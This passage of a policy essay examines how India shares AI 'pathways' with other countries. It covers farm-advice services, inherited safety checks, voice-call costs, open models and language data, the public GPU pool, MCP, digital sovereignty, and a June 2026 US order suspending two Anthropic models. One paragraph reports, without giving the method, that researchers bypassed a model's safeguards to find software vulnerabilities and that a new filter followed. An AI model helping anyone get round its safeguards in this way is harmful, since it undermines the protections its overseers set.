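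A fixed path can also be the wrong one for another country. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes how Brazil took farming methods from its Cerrado savannah to Mozambique, Ghana, Senegal and other African countries. The methods raised productivity in some regions but in some cases contributed to soil degradation and water stress. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia were then able to develop versions that used less water because they knew enough to see what was wrong. A pathway that spares a country most of the learning might also leave it with fewer people who can tell when the advice doesn't fit.

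India has also had trouble taking its projects to other countries. Its Pan-African e-Network linked Indian universities and hospitals with African institutions for remote teaching and medicine. The project transferred some technology, but Sharma and Munga report delays and confusion over who was responsible for what, which they blame on a top-down, overly bureaucratic partnership. EkStep expects the institutional parts of a pathway to move between sectors more easily than the technical parts, but the e-Network suggests that the institutional parts may be harder to move between countries.

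Sharma and Munga still favour cooperation between developing countries, which often share the same constraints. They want officials and engineers to have lasting places to test and revise systems together, and they want adopting governments to commit their own money, because otherwise cooperation may deepen their dependence. Mundel's hubs give a government outside money to spend, which helps with the launch but doesn't settle who pays for the upkeep that Maruwada says AI needs.

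### Speed and safety

The second tension Maruwada raised was between speed and safety. He asked Mundel where to draw the line when lives are at stake. Mundel didn't specify. He said he felt the urgency because hundreds of thousands of young children die each year while the world waits for better malaria vaccines, but that people in health want to examine the safety frameworks before going ahead. He considers a black box that gives health recommendations "almost never adequate". When a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, a colleague can check whether the doctor failed to ask the right question or recorded the answer wrongly, and Mundel wants AI systems to be auditable in the same way.

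MahaVISTAAR partly meets that demand by showing its sources, so an expert can check whether an answer matches them. Mundel asked for something closer to an explanation of why the model chose those sources or misread a question, which is harder to find out.

EkStep's answer is to require safety measures in every toolkit: tests for harmful output, a record of known failures, a way to hold someone accountable, and criteria for pausing the service. The next adopter inherits these checks and adds its own. Inherited checks are useful but could give adopters false confidence. A safe pesticide dose in Maharashtra may be wrong for a different product or crop in Ethiopia, and a system that passes its tests in Marathi may still fail in Amharic.

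Quick launches make this harder, because three weeks is enough time to install and test software but far too short to see how advice works out over a growing season. A new adopter could still launch that quickly with a few thousand farmers, then wait for a season's results before offering the service to millions.

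## Models, compute and digital sovereignty

Maruwada leaves organisations that follow a pathway to choose their own AI model, whether proprietary or home-grown. The rails he asks countries to share are know-how, not "a platform app or model", according to the Digital Watch transcript.

Under Maruwada's approach, a ministry that wants crop advice in Odia would reuse the tests, contracts and training materials from an earlier project, try several models and keep whichever did best for the money. An Indian model could be chosen, but the ministry wouldn't have to wait for one. By contrast, a government that wants a national model pays a company or laboratory to train one, and may then press ministries to use it.

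A ministry can choose only among models that exist, that it can afford and that remain available to it. Maruwada did not tell the panel how to meet these conditions. He didn't discuss small models or computing power, and when Dweck raised digital sovereignty in the last answer of the session, he thanked her and closed the session. The practical proposals come from EkStep, Nilekani and the Indian government.

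### A rupee a minute

On the panel, Trevor Mundel credited Nilekani with the idea of a "frugal innovation" that would suit poorer countries. EkStep Foundation puts the full cost of a voice-AI call at less than one rupee a minute, or about one US cent, including the phone connection, the software that turns speech into text, the language model that composes a reply and the software that speaks it. At that rate, the 300 rupees a month that Ambassador Kwatra's grocer might spend on AI would buy at least five hours of conversation.

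In January and February 2026, twenty organisations used 7.4 million minutes of these calls to reach about five million people, or roughly a minute and a half each. EkStep donated the minutes, so the trial is better evidence that the system can handle that many calls than that public bodies will pay for them. In a later programme, organisations paid less than a rupee a minute with no limit on use, but only for 100 days, and suppliers may not be able to keep offering that price.

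A low price also doesn't mean that a model is small, though a model with fewer parameters, the numbers set during training, needs less computation for each answer and can run on cheaper machines. At the February summit, Modi demonstrated glasses from the Indian company Sarvam AI that translate speech in 12 Indian languages on the device itself, according to Bean's *Impact, Development, and Deployment*. *AI for India* (2026), from IIT Madras's science magazine Shaastra, reports that Manabendra Saharia of IIT Delhi has built a prototype with 300 million parameters for interpreting satellite data on India.

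Frugality is one strand of Indian policy, but the government is also backing larger models. In August it told parliament that it had selected 20 Indian proposals for support, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The two models Sarvam has launched have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

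### Open models and the missing words

EkStep Foundation's main contribution to open models is AI4Bharat, the IIT Madras laboratory it funded. Its models handle speech recognition, translation and speech generation in all 22 of India's officially listed languages. They carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them. EkStep reports more than 450,000 downloads and 17,000 hours of speech data.

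The data may be harder to replace than the models. Shaastra gives the example of *hari ba*, the Ho people's name for a yellow flower they cook with tomatoes in Jharkhand. Asked for the recipe, an AI model treated the name as a misspelled Hindi phrase and explained how to stir-fry vegetables. To fill such gaps, Project Vaani at the Indian Institute of Science shows people pictures of local temples, bridges and rivers and records what they say about them. It has collected up to 2,000 images in each of 160 districts. Its leader, Prasanta Ghosh, prefers this to having people read from a script, which excludes those who can't read and hides how speech varies between districts.

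The Indian government runs AIKosh, a shared library that held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, according to PIB, the government's press office. By December 2025, users had downloaded items 26,000 times, an average of only a few times each, so most of the collection has probably had little use.

Open models help an adopter keep a service running because nobody can withdraw a copy already on the adopter's machines, but that copy becomes outdated. Sashikumaar Ganesan, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science who is building a scientific model, told Shaastra that companies release open models because doing so improves their own products, and that they may eventually stop. AI4Bharat's tools also cover only part of a voice service. They can transcribe a farmer's question in Marathi and convert the reply to speech, but the general model that writes the reply may still come from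 an American company.

### The public pool of chips

The government provides public compute through its IndiaAI Mission. Private companies supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and start-ups and researchers rent them at a subsidised price. In March 2026 the government told parliament that the pool had 38,231 GPUs, available at around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour (IANS, 2026). Suppliers' lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees over the first three rounds, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), so the subsidy covers about two-fifths of the cost. The government plans to add another 10,000 GPUs in the latest round.

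So far, however, Indian users haven't used the pool's full capacity. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government now expects to encourage the suppliers to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. By August it had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, ANI reported. That would keep 38,231 GPUs busy for only about ten days. The total may leave out the chips set aside for training India's large models, in which case the pool is busier than this suggests.

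Two weeks later, the same newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Business Standard, 2026) described a shortage, with founders and investors speaking of waiting three or four months for GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani of the payments company Juspay said, "I don't have enough GPUs, and I am bottlenecked." The two accounts could both be true, because a half-empty public pool doesn't help companies that want to own their chips, need a different type or don't qualify for the subsidy.

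For Maruwada's purposes, running models matters more than training them, and how an adopter pays to run a model could decide which one it picks. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, a small piece of text, so the bill grows with every question. An adopter that runs an open model on its own GPUs pays about the same regardless of use, until it needs more GPUs. A ministry with a few thousand users might sensibly rent a proprietary model, while one with millions has more reason to run an open model itself.

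In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Nishant Sahdev (2026) argues that the government is wrong to put compute before data. He cites an estimate that compute takes over 40 per cent of the mission's budget. Computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, he says, whereas nobody else will collect data in India's languages. The autumn shortage weakens his point about falling prices, at least for a start-up that needs chips now. His point about data is stronger, and it fits EkStep's view that most of the work lies outside the model.

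### Is there a UPI for AI?

To choose freely, adopters also need to be able to switch later. Irina Ghose of Anthropic told the panel that her company's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in 2024, could do for AI what UPI did for payments. MCP is a standard way for AI systems to connect to data and software tools. A farm-advice service might need weather from one source, market prices from another and crop yields from a third. Without a standard, developers may have to write a separate connection between each model and each source, so five models and ten sources could need 50 connections. With a shared standard, each model and each source needs to implement it only once, for a total of 15 implementations.

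This is useful for Maruwada's plan, because a department could prepare its crop data once and let several models use it. But the comparison with UPI is limited, because a rupee is worth the same whichever app sends it, while two models can read the same pest bulletin and recommend different doses. MCP can connect a new model to the old data, but somebody still has to check the model's answers in Marathi before farmers rely on them. MCP also doesn't determine who is liable for a wrong answer.

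India's government keeps control over UPI's rules and standards, as Vota (2026) notes in *Why India's Digital Public Infrastructure Will Democratize AI Usage*. MCP, by contrast, came from a company that sells AI models. But a common standard doesn't guarantee an even market. Apps from Google and Walmart lead UPI, according to Mishra (2026) in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, an article for the Asia-Pacific affairs site 9DASHLINE.

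VoicERA, an open-source system for voice services, is EkStep's own attempt at interchangeable parts. It runs on Bhashini, the government's translation platform, and works with different phone providers, speech engines and language models. EkStep promises "no vendor lock-in". Adopters can also run the system on their own premises, which matters to departments that can't send citizens' data elsewhere.

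### Three levels of sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a country's control over the data, operations and technology that its digital services depend on. Dweck described these three levels when Maruwada asked her about the hardest political or economic challenge in using AI at scale.

At the level of data, Brazil is bringing government data back into the country, onto clouds inside two state-owned companies. Dweck said that knowing where the data is "is not enough", so Brazil is also increasing its control over operations. She wants to be sure that public services will continue, and her ministry is using the state's purchasing power to get guarantees from suppliers. She was less clear about technology, the third level. Her example was the system, developed in India, that Brazil is testing for rural credit and age checks, so she doesn't seem to think a country must invent everything it uses.

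India's dependence on other countries also varies by level, and it is greatest for chips. An Indian department can keep farmers' records in India and run an open model on Indian machines, but more than two-thirds of the 18,693 GPUs in the pool's first round were Nvidia H100s. Digital India, the government's digital programme, acknowledges that one country makes most of the world's GPUs. The government is finalising a plan for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, but a working chip is still a long way off. Bean suggests that the United States could recertify ageing GPUs for export to India's public pool, which would help but also leave Washington with a say over the supply.

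### The order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, nearly 3 am in India, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

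The US government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan's report for the German broadcaster DW, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), confirms that the restrictions ended.

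The direct damage to Indian public services was probably small, because the two models had been out for three days and a farm-advice line running on an older Claude model would have kept working. The precedent is more worrying, because a similar order covering every model could stop such a service overnight. Shaastra reports that Indian developers, think tanks and policy analysts responded by calling for independent AI infrastructure.

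Interchangeable models address part of this worry well. A department that has already tested a second model can switch within days, and the shared tests in a pathway should make that easier. But the second model must not be subject to the same restrictions. Sobhan reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so moving from one American company to another might not have helped anyone who needed the very latest model. An open model on Indian machines would be a safer reserve, and it may well be good enough for questions about pests or milk yields.

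Maruwada's plan would be stronger if every pathway required a tested alternative model. Without one, an adopter could be stuck with its first choice, since a department under pressure to launch has little reason to pay for a backup it hopes never to use.

### A digital colony

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, thinks India needs its own models. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) reported his warning in October, and he repeated it in November. He compared the present with colonial times, when India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. According to Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he said India now exports data and imports intelligence.

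He has a commercial interest in this. Sarvam sells Indian models and receives subsidised public compute, in return for which the government may take a 1 to 2 per cent stake in the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. But he also has ties to Maruwada's work. Sarvam was the technology partner in EkStep's trial of voice calls, and EkStep lists both Sarvam and Anthropic among its partners.

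Maruwada's account of AI makes Raghavan's warning harder to dismiss. He expects models to improve with use, but he didn't say whose models. If Indian farmers' questions help train a foreign company's model, India may have to pay to benefit from its own experience. If the adopter keeps the data and can use it with any model, much of the benefit stays in India. A contract can decide this, so the terms an adopter agrees to may matter as much as the model it chooses.

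Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs the government-funded BharatGen project, gives a reason to build Indian models that would apply even if foreign ones were always available. He told Shaastra that models trained mostly on Western text carry assumptions about reasoning and social relationships, and that a foreign service won't reliably answer a question in Marathi about a Maharashtra government order on water. BharatGen has built an assistant, MahaGPT, for such orders. A general model could close some of this gap by looking up the text of an order before it answers, much as MahaVISTAAR looks up farm advice, but the assumptions are harder to remove that way.

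Saharia calls it "a false choice" to say that India must either compete at the frontier or merely adapt other people's open models. His satellite model falls between the two, although he developed it with Nvidia. BharatGen has taken another middle course by joining Project Tapestry, in which seven countries plan to build frontier models together while each keeps its own data and computers and can train its own version.

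Maya Sherman, an AI policy researcher and former Israeli innovation attaché in India, doubts that any country can be fully independent in AI. In Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026), she says that no nation has achieved it, and cites the Brookings Institution's view that countries instead "manage dependencies". Dweck had said that perhaps two countries were fully sovereign. Sherman expects groups of countries to form, with each specialising in part of what an AI system needs.

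Her view suits Maruwada's approach, but a country still needs to work out which technologies it could survive losing. India could replace a language model in a farm-advice service fairly quickly, but not its supply of GPUs.

### Public infrastructure and private firms

Kushang Mishra argues in 9DASHLINE that India offers its "public" infrastructure as an alternative to the American model while giving private companies an outsized role in it. The political economist Jacqueline Hicks calls this "digital ID capitalism", using Aadhaar as an example. Mishra adds that large Western companies dominate even the systems India is proudest of, through payment apps and the cloud services that host those systems.

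The GPU pool strengthens the criticism. Fourteen companies won bids to supply it, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services, all of them connected to large Indian business groups. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, wrote in early 2024 that a public-private partnership for GPUs, then only a proposal, would probably leave the distribution of power largely unchanged. The plan to let suppliers sell capacity worldwide suggests that the government cares at least as much about keeping them profitable as about reserving the chips for Indian users.

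Mishra also reports the usual defence that Indian companies need state support against Western rivals that started with an unfair advantage. That may justify contracts for Jio or Tata, but it hardly explains why Google and Walmart benefit so much from UPI. Vota argues more convincingly that the state can keep control of the core systems and their rules while companies compete to build on them, and that smaller firms gain access to computing they couldn't otherwise afford.

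This answer works better for payments than for AI. India can change UPI's rules, and Google has to follow them to stay in the market. India had no comparable power over Anthropic in June, when the American government made the decision. The state has more control over the compute it buys. Under the new bidding terms it will pay for five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out to applicants, and it has ordered a separate high-performance system for a government data centre in Delhi.
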